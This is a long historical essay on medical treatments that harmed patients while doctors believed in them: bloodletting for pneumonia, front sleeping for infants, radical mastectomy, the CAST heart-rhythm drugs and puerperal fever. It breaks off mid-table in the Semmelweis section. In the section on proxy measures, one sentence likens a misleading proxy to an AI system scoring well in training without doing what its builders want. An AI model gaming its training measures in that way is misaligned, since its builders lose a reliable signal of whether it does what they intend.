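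The theory behind bloodletting changed over the centuries. Galen's followers thought that it removed excess heat and corrected an imbalance among the body's four fluids, or humours. By the early 19th century, many doctors thought of the body more as a system of pipes. In *The Open Body Closed*, Drakman (2024) studied more than 8,000 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors and found that the reports hardly ever mentioned humours or balance. These doctors bled patients to clear blockages and restore a steady flow.

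In Paris, François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and doctors who followed him put leeches on the skin over the organ they suspected. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to *The bloodletting controversy*, an article by the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia in the James Lind Library. *The Lancet*, founded in 1823 and still one of the world's leading medical journals, was named after the knife used for bleeding patients.

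Bleeding also had a visible effect. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, an anonymous British review of 1836, noted that losing blood relieves breathlessness quickly, and suggested that this was why doctors "in all ages and countries" had used bleeding for inflamed lungs.

### What Pierre Louis counted

Pierre Louis, a Paris hospital physician, doubted Broussais. In his "numerical method", he recorded cases carefully, sorted them into groups and compared the proportions who died. He published his first results on bloodletting in 1828 and expanded them into a book in 1835. His main series covered patients who had been healthy until they developed pneumonia. All of them were bled at some point, so he compared those first bled early in the illness with those first bled late.

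| Day of first bleeding | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 41 | 18 | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 36 | 9 | 25% |

If bleeding saved lives, early bleeding should have saved more of them. Louis found that early bleeding was associated with an illness about three days shorter but with many more deaths. He called the second result "startling and apparently absurd".

Louis's figures have serious weaknesses. The early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty, and pneumonia is more dangerous for the old. The late group also had an advantage because it included only patients who had lived until at least the fifth day. Louis suspected that these patients might already be past the worst, but he found no difference in the severity of their symptoms. The groups were also small. Morabia's reanalysis gives a p-value of 0.07, which means that if the timing of bleeding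 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. Above all, every patient was bled, so the figures cannot show that bleeding killed anyone, though they do make a large benefit from early bleeding unlikely.

Louis himself concluded only that bleeding had narrow limits. He still recommended it for severe inflammation of important organs, and he advised doctors to use the lancet rather than leeches.

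Louis's bedside notes, which the 1836 review translates at length, show better than the death rates how good doctors fooled themselves. A young man came to the hospital within a day of falling ill with pneumonia, and a doctor bled him until he fainted. The next day he had less pain and looked natural, and many on the ward round thought his pneumonia was cured. But Louis listened to his chest and found that the disease had spread. It kept spreading until the fifth day, and the man began to recover only on the ninth or tenth.

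Louis also noticed that the rust-coloured sputum typical of pneumonia cleared up within one to three days in patients first bled late, but took longer in those first bled early. Bleeding therefore seemed to work faster when doctors started it later. Louis explained that the late patients were already near the natural end of their illness.

### How the defenders answered

A Paris journal managed by Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, a professor famous for heavy bleeding, accepted Louis's facts but concluded that he had bled his patients too little. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a digest for English readers published in July 1835, summarises the argument. Bouillaud took more than four and a half pounds of blood from a typical pneumonia patient, while Louis seldom took more than two and a half. About one in eight and a half of Bouillaud's patients died, compared with more than one in three in Louis's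 main series. The comparison would be informative only if the two men's patients were equally old and equally ill. If doctors can always blame deaths on too small a dose, they will never treat deaths as evidence against the remedy.

Alfred Donné, a former pupil of Louis, identified the study's real flaw when he wrote that the only correct way to learn what bleeding does is to compare patients who were bled with equally severe cases that were not. Yet he then said he was convinced by Bouillaud's method because only one of 23 patients he had seen treated that way had died, though again all of them had been bled.

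Others objected to counting itself. *The French road to Gavarret's clinical application of probabilistic thinking Part 2* (Tröhler, 2020) describes two debates in the Paris academies. In 1835 the physician François Double complained in a report on treatments for bladder stones that statistics treat a man only as a fraction of the species. Two years later Benigno Risueño d'Amador argued, over seven sessions, against turning medicine into a lottery. He asked what would happen to the minority if doctors adopted whatever suited the majority.

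An average does not tell a doctor which patients will benefit, but clinical experience doesn't either, because nobody can both bleed a patient and leave the same patient alone to compare the results. Louis had already answered that counting is necessary because no one can judge a single case exactly (James Lind Library's *Louis PCA (1835)* reprints the passage).

Jules Gavarret, a physician who had studied under the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, published a method that Louis had lacked for calculating how large a difference chance alone might produce between two groups. His 1840 textbook told doctors to treat anything smaller as no difference. He thought a reliable comparison needed about 300 patients in each group, or at least 200, which was several times as many as Louis had. Tröhler notes that the book attracted little attention from physicians outside Germany.

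### How long bloodletting lasted

In 1838 a British reviewer of a German book, *On the Injurious Consequences of Unnecessary and Immoderate Bloodletting*, dismissed its warnings as exaggerated and wrote that the treatment's fitness was considered "fully demonstrated" in Britain. By 1860 many practitioners had given up general bleeding almost entirely, as Southgate observed in *An Essay Read before the Medical Association of the State of Georgia*, where he asked whether this was an advance or a retreat. Spillman, who had practiced in Kentucky for 35 years, was certain it was a retreat. He wrote in *Bloodletting Then and Now* in 1867 that he had met many cases in which he could not have succeeded without the lancet.

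Bloodletting survived longest in a narrower form. William Osler, perhaps the most admired physician of his time, recommended moderate bleeding for pneumonia in his 1892 textbook. Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, found the advice still in the 1947 edition, more than a century after Louis's book. By then, the purpose of bleeding was to relieve the heart when it began to fail.

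Nobody can say how much of the decline was due to Louis. Broussais's theory was already losing support when the book came out, and Drakman describes doctors abandoning bleeding gradually and with little debate. She attributes this partly to a new view of the body, in which losing blood meant losing strength. Historians have also pointed to competition from homeopaths and pressure from patients, though these led some doctors to defend bleeding more fiercely.

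Brabin also combined 19th-century hospital reports on pneumonia and found that 19.9% of 2,648 patients treated with bleeding died, compared with 12.8% of 3,486 treated without it. Bleeding probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because most of the unbled patients came later and had different care. When Edinburgh's infirmary stopped bleeding patients, the death rate fell from 34.3% to 2.6%, but in Stockholm it fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%. No one has tested bleeding for pneumonia in a randomised trial. Even if bleeding caused the whole gap of seven deaths per 100 patients, a doctor who bled a dozen pneumonia patients a year would have caused less than one extra death annually, in addition to the one or two that would have happened anyway.

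### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

In the second half of the 20th century, doctors and childcare authors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after investigation. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. Until the mid-1950s, nearly all favoured the back or side. From 1954 to 1988, a substantial share recommended the front.

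In the 1955 edition of his hugely popular *Baby and Child Care*, the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock recommended that babies sleep on their backs. In 1956 he recommended that they sleep on their fronts. He explained in 1958 that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, and might flatten one side of its head by always turning towards the middle of the room. Other authors added that sleeping on the front reduced wind and made breathing easier.

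Putting babies to sleep on their fronts seemed sensible, and parents could see some of the benefits, since these babies do sleep longer and have rounder heads. But a review by Gilbert and colleagues found no clear sign that babies on their backs inhale more vomit.

An earlier warning came in 1944, when Harold Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. A public campaign against front sleeping followed. The next year a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that only the rubber sheet reduced the oxygen they breathed. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. The campaign soon ended. Woolley had tested whether bedding cut off babies' oxygen, but he had not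 explained why so many of the babies who died were face down.

To find out when the danger of front sleeping could have been known, Gilbert and colleagues searched almost 2,900 abstracts and found 40 suitable studies. Nearly all were case-control studies, which compare babies who died with living babies from the same community. In one from New Zealand, 73% of the babies who died had been on their fronts, compared with 43% of the living babies. The odds of having been on the front were therefore 73 to 27 for the babies who died and 43 to 57 for the living babies. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.6. Because SIDS is rare, this means that front sleepers had roughly 3.6 times the risk.

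They then added the studies in order of publication and recalculated the combined odds ratio each time. After the second study, in 1970, the odds ratio for front sleeping compared with back sleeping was already 2.93 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Chance is an unlikely explanation because the whole interval is above 1.

The date of 1970 somewhat overstates how early doctors could have known, though. It rests on two studies, and the first study's results for each position were not published until 1972, and then only as a chart. That study also compared the position in which dead babies were found with the usual position of living ones, and a baby may not always be found in its usual position. When Gilbert and colleagues compared sleeping on the front with all other positions together, the result did not become statistically significant until 1986. A careful reader in the early 1970s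 would have had good reason to investigate further, but not proof.

No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers were collecting the data. Abraham Bergman, who led a large American study, found that 85% of SIDS victims had been on their fronts. He claimed that the proportion was about the same among other babies, but reported no figures for them. Donné had criticised Louis 135 years earlier for the same mistake of leaving out a comparison group.

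Advice finally changed after Susan Beal, an Australian researcher, published the first overview of the studies in 1988. Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against front sleeping in 1992. SIDS then fell by 50 to 70% in many countries. In some countries the fall began before the campaigns, according to the AAFP's *Clinical Evidence Handbook*. Still, the speed of the decline and the consistency of the case-control studies leave little doubt that front sleeping had been killing babies.

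Gilbert and colleagues estimated the toll in England and Wales by assuming that, without the harmful advice, the SIDS rate after the first month of life would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, the rate in the year after the campaign. Deaths above that rate from 1974 to 1991 came to 11,000, or nearly 12 a week. They put the toll in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. They call the British calculation crude. It attributes the whole difference to the advice, including any part due to other causes that changed at the same time. Even so, half the combined total would be about 30,000 babies.

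### Deaths too rare for one doctor to notice

Even a brilliant paediatrician could have missed the harm of putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Suppose a doctor looks after 50 newborns a year for 30 years, and that SIDS kills one in 1,000 babies who sleep on their backs and three in 1,000 who sleep on their fronts. The doctor would expect 1.5 deaths if every baby slept on its back and 4.5 if every baby slept on its front. Chance easily hides a difference that small. About one in six doctors who gave the harmful advice would see two deaths or fewer, while more than four in ten who gave the safe advice would see two or more. In a country with 700,000 births a year, the same difference in risk would mean 1,400 extra deaths a year.

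*Obstructive sleep apnea is position dependent in young infants* includes a similar calculation, using Finland's low SIDS rates from before the campaigns. A study would need more than 7,600 infants to detect the danger of front sleeping, and more than 76,000 to detect the much smaller danger of side sleeping. The doctor with 50 newborns a year would take 152 years to see 7,600.

The harm done by popular advice can also be hard for researchers to see. While experts recommended front sleeping, the families who followed the advice tended to have babies at low risk for other reasons, such as better living conditions. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. It would help explain why the pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. They warn that the effect could completely hide a smaller danger.

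### Did these doctors lack statistics rather than competence?

A lack of statistics, which AI developers have in abundance, is only a partial defence of these doctors' competence. Physicians of Louis's time had no accepted way to tell a real difference from chance before Gavarret, but many of them knew about comparison and resisted it. Brabin recounts that the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who died in 1644, had proposed a randomised comparison of fever patients treated with and without bleeding. British doctors were calling for numerical methods by the 1770s, as Tröhler (2010) documents.

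The reply fails for advice on how infants should sleep, because significance tests and case-control studies were routine by 1970. A randomised trial, by then the accepted test for new drugs, would have needed thousands of babies, but researchers could have combined the studies they had. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that such systematic reviews were not yet common. The people giving the advice could have used statistics to check it but did not, perhaps because they saw nothing in their own patients that made them doubt it.

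## Treatments justified by a theory or by the wrong measure

Doctors who measure their results carefully can still do harm if they measure the wrong thing. In the early 20th century, surgeons recorded how often breast cancers grew back where they had operated. That rate fell, but the operations were disabling women without lengthening their lives. In the 1980s, heart specialists recorded their patients' heartbeats for hours at a time. The recordings showed improvement, but the specialists' drugs were killing people. Both groups relied on a proxy measure that a plausible theory connected to survival.

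### What Halsted removed and why

William Halsted, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins Hospital, described the radical mastectomy in 1894. At that time, women often came to a surgeon late, with tumours up to five inches across that bled and became infected (Montini and Graham, 2015, *Entrenched practices and other biases*). Surgeons could cut these tumours out, but in most cases the cancer returned in the same place.

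Halsted's explanation drew on a model that the pathologist Rudolf Virchow proposed in about 1840. In this model, a breast cancer starts at one point, grows outwards and travels along the lymph vessels to the glands in the armpit. The glands filter out cancer cells, and the disease reaches the bones and vital organs only once the glands are full. *Surgery Triggers Outgrowth of Latent Distant Disease in Breast Cancer* compares these successive defences to the curtain walls of a medieval citadel. If the model was right, a surgeon who removed everything inside the last unbroken wall would cure the patient.

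Halsted therefore removed the whole breast, the skin over it, the chest muscles under it and the armpit glands. He took them out in one piece because he feared that cutting through diseased tissue would spread the cancer. He did this to every patient, whether or not the muscles and glands looked diseased, and he later urged surgeons to clear the area above the collarbone as well. The operation left women with deformity, poor shoulder movement and chronic swelling from blocked lymph vessels, according to the review *Breast Cancer Surgery*.

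### Why fewer recurrences looked like cures

In earlier surgeons' reports, the cancer came back at the site of the operation in 50 to 85% of patients. Halsted recorded 6%, according to *De-Escalating the Management of In Situ and Invasive Breast Cancer*. The rates in his 1907 series were higher, with 9% recurring at the site and another 16% nearby (Mann (2025), *ASBrS Keynote Address*), but still far lower than his predecessors'.

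Halsted had also noticed that many patients had a local recurrence before they died of cancer elsewhere. He and his followers concluded that local recurrence caused the distant disease, so preventing recurrence should save lives. But the same sequence would occur if the cancer had already spread before the operation and a lump on the chest was easier to notice than one in the liver.

Suppose that 100 women have surgery and that in 60 of them the cancer has already spread to distant organs, in deposits too small to detect. The cancer returns locally in 60 women after the older operation and in six after Halsted's, but 60 die of distant disease after either one. Halsted's operation prevents 54 local recurrences, which spares those women an open tumour on the chest, but it saves no lives.

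Deaths did not shake surgeons' confidence either. Montini and Graham write that when a patient died of the cancer despite the operation, surgeons decided that they had operated too late or too cautiously. Bouillaud had answered Louis similarly, saying that Louis bled his patients too little. Even a very skilled surgeon who reasons this way will respond to deaths by removing more tissue.

The results that mattered also took years to appear. Around 1970, many people thought that a woman who had lived five years without a recurrence of breast cancer was probably cured. Researchers who followed patients for longer found that a substantial share of recurrences and deaths came after the fifth year, according to AuntMinnie's *Mastectomy survival not enhanced by choosing radiation therapy over radical surgery*.

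### Fisher's trial

A few doctors had tried smaller operations. In 1941, Robert McWhirter in Scotland began treating patients with radiation and simple mastectomy, which removes only the breast. George Crile Jr., an American surgeon influenced by McWhirter, published results with smaller operations in 1961. Even so, the number of radical mastectomies in the United States rose every year until 1968.

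Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, had a rival theory. He thought breast cancer had often spread through the body by the time anyone found it, so removing more tissue from the chest would do little to improve survival. He published a critique of standard practice in 1970. The next year, the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), a network of hospitals that ran cancer trials, began testing this idea in a trial called B-04.

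Surgeons who took part had to let chance decide which operation a woman received. Many refused because they were sure the smaller operation would lead to more deaths, although they could only find out through a trial. They also had professional and financial reasons to prefer the larger operation. Montini and Graham point out that radical mastectomy had set surgeons apart from general doctors, who could offer only comfort, and that American surgeons were paid by the operation. In 1986, surgeons at a New York hospital still earned more from a mastectomy than from a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour and a little tissue around it.

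B-04 compared treatments in two groups of women. The 1,079 women whose armpit glands felt normal had a radical mastectomy, a simple mastectomy with radiation, or a simple mastectomy alone, with the glands removed later only if cancer appeared in them. The 586 women whose glands felt cancerous had either a radical mastectomy or a simple mastectomy with radiation. Fisher's team published the final results in *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002). The table gives hazard ratios for death, meaning the death rate with the smaller operation divided by the rate with the radical one.

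| Armpit glands at the start | Treatment compared with radical mastectomy | Hazard ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt normal | Simple mastectomy and radiation | 1.08 | 0.91 to 1.28 |
| Felt normal | Simple mastectomy alone | 1.03 | 0.87 to 1.23 |
| Felt cancerous | Simple mastectomy and radiation | 1.06 | 0.89 to 1.27 |

All three ratios are close to 1, and chance could easily explain the differences. They don't prove that the operations are exactly equal, and Fisher's team acknowledged that the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. But surgeons had removed women's chest muscles because they thought it made the difference between cure and death, a far larger benefit than the trial could have missed.

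The strongest evidence against Halsted's theory came from the glands that surgeons left in place. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* reports that about 40% of the women in the first set who had a radical mastectomy had cancer in their armpit glands. Because the treatments were assigned at random, a similar share of the women who had only a simple mastectomy must have had it too. Yet only about 18% of the simple mastectomy group later developed cancer in the armpit that needed an operation, and the group lived about as long as the women who had the radical operation. If the glands were the last barrier to cancer spreading through the body, leaving cancer in them should have led to many more deaths.

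### Patients who refused the operation

Women began to resist the radical mastectomy while the trial was still under way. Surgeons usually took a sample of the lump and removed the breast under the same anaesthetic, so a woman could go to sleep without knowing whether she had cancer and wake up without a breast. Rose Kushner, an American journalist who found a lump in 1974, insisted on having the biopsy first and refused the radical operation. The next year she published a book urging other women to demand the same choice. In 1979 she served on a National Institutes of Health expert panel that recommended separating the biopsy from the surgery and no longer treated Halsted's operation as the standard.

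Popular magazines with millions of readers also covered the dispute. In 1985 the surgeon Susan Love told a television interviewer that lumpectomy had come from women who refused mastectomy, not from doctors looking for a better way. Her account is unfair to McWhirter, Crile and Fisher, but patients did put pressure on surgeons that a journal article could not. Neither Kushner nor B-04 can have started the decline, since the American numbers peaked three years before the trial began. Montini and Graham think it helped that surgeons could switch to a similar operation, modified to spare the chest muscles.

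### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have premature beats, extra contractions of the heart's lower chambers that they often don't feel. DeMets and Friedman note in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that such beats are associated with a fourfold higher death rate. By the early 1980s, doctors had drugs that could suppress these beats, and most cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives.

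Cardiologists had more evidence than the correlation between premature beats and death. Some patients had died while wearing a portable heart recorder, and in about 80% of the sudden electrical deaths, the recordings showed a very fast rhythm turning into fibrillation, a quivering in which the heart pumps no blood. Premature beats still predicted death after researchers adjusted for the severity of heart damage. Researchers could also trigger the dangerous fast rhythm with an electrical stimulus, and in many patients the drugs prevented it. *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman 2015) uses this evidence to rebut the common claim that cardiologists had simply mistaken a correlation for a cause.

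The first systematic review of the existing trials, in 1983, found no sign that anti-arrhythmic drugs reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. Doctors also knew that the drugs could make rhythms worse, which early studies had found in roughly 11% of patients. Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who had done most to develop the theory, recommended drugs only for a minority of patients with severe disturbances.

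The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless approved two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, on the evidence that they suppressed premature heartbeats. It relied on a conference of experts that had accepted suppression as a stand-in for survival. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the conference, had research grants from at least a dozen companies with an interest in its conclusion. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, calls the result "manufactured certainty", because the experts only appeared to agree.

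By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs, according to a manufacturers' estimate cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In June 1987 the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began enrolling patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. The patients had survived a heart attack and had frequent premature beats that caused few or no symptoms. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and follow them for three years.

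Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The investigators kept only those in whom a drug suppressed at least 80% of the premature beats, and excluded anyone whose rhythm got worse or who couldn't tolerate the drugs. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this first phase and 1,727 (75%) had responded. The investigators then randomly assigned each responder to continue on the drug that had worked or to receive an identical-looking placebo.

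The investigators' statistical plan tested only for a benefit. An independent board monitoring the results asked for stronger evidence before anyone declared the drugs a success, and added a warning threshold for harm. The board saw its first figures in September 1988, when there had been 19 sudden deaths in one group and three in the other. The groups were labelled only X and Y, and the board chose not to ask which one was taking the drugs because there had been so few deaths.

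The board learned the answer in March 1989 and stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on either drug (7.7%) had died in an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). After late reports arrived, the count of deaths and cardiac arrests was 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

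CAST continued with moricizine alone. In the original trial, every patient had received a drug during the first phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs caused the deaths that occurred then. The investigators now gave half of the new patients a placebo during the first two weeks as well. Seventeen patients on moricizine died suddenly in those two weeks, compared with three on placebo. The board ended the trial in July 1991, when the chance that longer treatment would turn out to help was also below 10%.

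The investigators randomised only patients whose premature beats were suppressed by the drugs, because they wanted to know whether suppression saves lives, and a patient whose beats persist on the drug can't help to answer that. This also favoured the drugs, since everyone in the main comparison had passed the test that doctors used to decide whether the treatment was working. A cardiologist who prescribed flecainide and saw the premature beats disappear from the heart recording had done everything that good practice required, but the drug had more than doubled the patient's risk of dying.

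Clinical experience would probably have reassured that cardiologist. At the death rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months, instead of 0.6 without them. Comparing patients who responded with those who didn't would have been even more misleading. In the CAST trials, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and most of that gap remained after researchers adjusted for age and heart disease. Easy suppression was a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor could easily have credited the drug.

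### How a proxy can improve while patients get worse

A drug may affect survival in several ways, and a proxy measure usually covers only one of them. A drug that suppresses premature beats may prevent some deaths by doing so but cause others, for example by starting a new and fatal rhythm. A heart recording can suggest that suppressing the beats prevents deaths, but it gives no information about the deaths the drug causes in other ways. In CAST, the drugs caused about 4.6 more deaths per 100 patients than they prevented over ten months. The trial showed that these patients should not take the drugs, but it could not show whether the premature beats were themselves harmless, and nobody knew exactly how the drugs had killed.

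Anyone who ranked drugs by the heart recording would also have put flecainide above beta blockers, an older class of heart drug that improved survival after a heart attack. Maloney notes that this improvement seemed to have nothing to do with suppressing premature beats.

Medicine needs proxies because deaths can take years to accumulate, and waiting for them makes a trial slow and expensive. A proxy is safest when researchers have checked that, for that kind of treatment, changing the proxy also changes the outcome patients care about. A measure that predicts death among untreated patients may stop predicting it once doctors use treatments to change that measure, much as an AI system can score well in training without doing what its builders want.

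### How many people the drugs killed

The deaths in CAST are well established, but the number of deaths outside it is disputed. In his 1995 book *Deadly Medicine*, the journalist Thomas Moore claimed that drugs for irregular heartbeats had killed more than 50,000 people in the two years CAST was enrolling patients. Holman gives estimates of 240,000 to 700,000 for the whole decade, and *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands a year.

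Such estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. In CAST, encainide and flecainide raised patients' risk of death by 4.6 percentage points over ten months. If all 200,000 people taking the two drugs had faced the same extra risk, the drugs would have killed roughly 11,000 people a year. But doctors also prescribed them for other rhythm problems, often to people who had never had a heart attack and whose risk may have been much lower. Much higher totals require assuming that older drugs of the same broad class, which far more people took, were also lethal.

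Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested Moore's claim against national statistics. American deaths from coronary disease fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no change in the trend as sales of the new drugs rose and then collapsed. The researchers calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up clearly.

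Their result makes it hard to believe that the two new drugs killed a very large number of people. It is weaker evidence about the whole class, because total sales did not grow when the new drugs arrived, and any deaths the older drugs caused at a steady rate throughout the decade would already have been part of the trend. Anderson was also not neutral, since Holman counts him among the industry-supported researchers who had argued for wider use of the drugs in the 1980s. Encainide and flecainide probably killed thousands of people, but nobody has a reliable figure.

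### Whether the doctors were at fault

Halsted's theory was reasonable in 1894. It fitted what surgeons could see under a microscope and at autopsy, and no drug could treat cancer that had spread. His operation controlled large tumours better than any before it, and some of his patients were cured. Over time, the operation became harder to justify. By 1965 doctors had published four reports or trials comparing radical mastectomy with less extensive surgery, and in the whole series up to 1990 only one, from 1972, favoured the radical operation. Mammograms were also finding tumours far smaller than those Halsted had designed the operation to treat.

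The cardiologists' theory was arguably better supported than Halsted's. Philosophers disagree about what went wrong. Jeremy Howick blames reasoning from biological mechanisms when trials of survival were needed. Holman blames the companies, which paid for research and lectures by doctors who favoured wide use. He notes that sales of Mexitil, a related drug that CAST had not tested, rose 45% the following year. He thinks doctors who were prescribing because of the theory would have stopped prescribing the related drugs too.

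Holman's inference is too quick, because doctors could have concluded in good faith that CAST had exposed two bad drugs and not a bad theory. The monitoring board let the moricizine trial continue partly because that drug worked differently. Anderson and colleagues found that sales of the subclass containing encainide and flecainide fell by 75%, so most doctors acted on the direct evidence. Still, money helps explain why treatments based on an unproven theory reached so many patients so quickly, and why Lown's limits had so little effect.

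Either way, the doctors' errors were not the gross kind that LeCun and Pinker have in mind, because the treatments had passed the tests that surgeons and drug companies gave them. Greater ability made the harm worse. A clumsy surgeon could not have removed so much of a woman's chest and kept her alive. Doctors preferred encainide and flecainide to older drugs because these two suppressed more premature beats and were easier to tolerate. Fewer patients in CAST received moricizine because it suppressed premature beats less well.

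## Patients who could not object and critics who were not heard

Doctors have sometimes rejected good evidence that they were harming patients, either because of who supplied it or because of what it implied about them. In Vienna in the 1840s, poor women tried to avoid giving birth in a hospital clinic where about one in nine mothers died. The clinic belonged to one of Europe's leading medical schools, and its doctors were carrying the fatal infection on their hands.

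The correction version of the competence argument therefore holds only if skilled people can notice harm and are willing both to hear about it from patients, junior colleagues and rivals and to accept that they caused it.

### Gordon's table and Holmes's cases

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is an infection that follows childbirth. It killed an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 women in England and Wales in the 18th and 19th centuries, according to *Bacteriological research and 'puerperal' fever*. Before anyone knew about bacteria, doctors blamed bad air, changes in the weather, spiced drinks or milk that had entered the womb.

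An epidemic of puerperal fever began in Aberdeen in December 1789. Alexander Gordon, a former naval surgeon who had studied midwifery in London, attended most of the patients. Scott explains in *Alexander Gordon and puerperal fever* that Gordon made a table of almost every case, with the date and the names of the people who had attended the woman. Women in outlying villages stayed well if a local midwife delivered their babies, but most fell ill if the midwife came from the city. Bad air could not easily explain this difference. Gordon could trace the disease from one patient to the next through a midwife or doctor, and he could usually predict from the midwife's name who would fall ill. Abrams reports in *A Prophet in his Own Country* that 76 women caught the fever in three years and 28 of them died.

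Gordon wrote in his 1795 treatise, "I myself was the means of carrying the infection". He told doctors and nurses to wash carefully and fumigate their clothes. Aberdeen's doctors, midwives and public turned against him. The University of Aberdeen's *200-year-old medical manuscript given new life* says the outrage forced him to leave the city, though Scott notes that the navy had recalled him. Gordon was equally confident in his treatment, which was wrong. He bled and purged his patients heavily, which can only have harmed them. His table supported the advice about washing, but a colleague who judged him by reputation could not have told the good advice from the bad.

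In 1843 the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Contagiousness Of Puerperal Fever*, collected similar reports from both sides of the Atlantic. In one, a midwife at a Manchester charity delivered 30 women in a month, and 16 of them caught the fever and died. The charity's 25 other midwives delivered about 380 women a month in the same districts and had no cases. In another, a doctor lost so many patients that he handed his deliveries to his partner, who saw no childbed fever for a month. When the doctor returned to work, the first woman he attended died of it.

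In January 1843 Charles Meigs, a leading Philadelphia obstetrician, introduced a report by a colleague named Rutter, who had seen 70 cases in the recent epidemic. Meigs offered a more comfortable explanation in *Letter from Dr. Meigs*, that Rutter had probably seen so many because he had the largest midwifery practice in the city. A larger practice explains a larger number of cases, but not a higher proportion. Practice size therefore can't explain the Manchester midwife's losses, because more than half her patients died, while colleagues who together had over twelve times as many deliveries lost none to the fever.

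Meigs later wrote that he preferred to attribute such deaths to "accident, or Providence". Hugh Hodge, another Philadelphia professor, told his students in 1852 that he hoped to free them from the dread of becoming "the minister of evil" to a woman in childbirth. Holmes quotes both men in his 1855 reprint of *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* and remarks that Meigs objected to contagion mainly because it seemed improbable and would be very inconvenient for him.

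Around 1850 a reviewer of *Essays on the Puerperal Fever, and Other Diseases Peculiar to Women*, a collection that included Gordon's treatise, wrote that if Gordon was right, every conscientious doctor who met a case would face "a fearful anxiety", having to either risk killing the next patient or stop working. Holmes thought that a doctor under suspicion should stay away from patients. A doctor who lived by delivering babies would lose income by accepting the evidence, and would also have to admit to having killed people.

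Holmes had support, however. He thought that few authorities still denied contagion, and many British doctors had accepted it. When Meigs published a book on childbed fever, a London reviewer disagreed with him on every main issue, and the American notice *Healthy Doctrine* (1856) called the book dangerous to Meigs's reputation. Professors could still teach students for years that the disease was not contagious, and their authority made the error more harmful.

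### What women in Vienna knew

The Vienna General Hospital treated poor women free in its maternity wards if they agreed to let students practise on them. From about 1840, one clinic trained doctors and the other trained midwives. The day of the week determined which clinic a woman went to. The historian Irvine Loudon reports in the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* that from 1840 to 1846, 98.4 women died per 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic, compared with 36.2 in the midwives' clinic.

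The women knew that the doctors' clinic was dangerous, and some tried to arrive on the other clinic's days. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* describes dying women who thought treatment was the first step towards death and so insisted that they felt well. A commission in 1846 blamed the deaths on foreigners, poor ventilation and dirty linen. The authorities had already made the two clinics exchange wards, but the deaths continued in the doctors' new wards.

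Good medical science had made the clinic more dangerous. In the hospital's first four decades, when doctors did not routinely perform post-mortems, 12.5 mothers died per 1,000 deliveries. In 1823 a new director introduced regular post-mortems for teaching, and over the next ten years the death rate was 53 per 1,000. Medical students handled corpses in the morning and then examined women in labour without washing their hands, while student midwives did no post-mortems.

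Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became the first assistant in the doctors' clinic in July 1846. He tried several explanations for the mothers' deaths. One was fear of the priest who rang a bell as he walked through the ward to the dying, so Semmelweis asked the priest to take another route, but the deaths continued. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him with a scalpel during a post-mortem, and the damage in Kolletschka's body resembled that in the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that students and doctors were carrying particles from corpses into the women. In mid-May he made the students and doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

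Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's monthly figures.

| Period | Deaths among women admitted | Share who died | Conditions in the doctors' clinic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% | Regular post-mortems, no chlorine |
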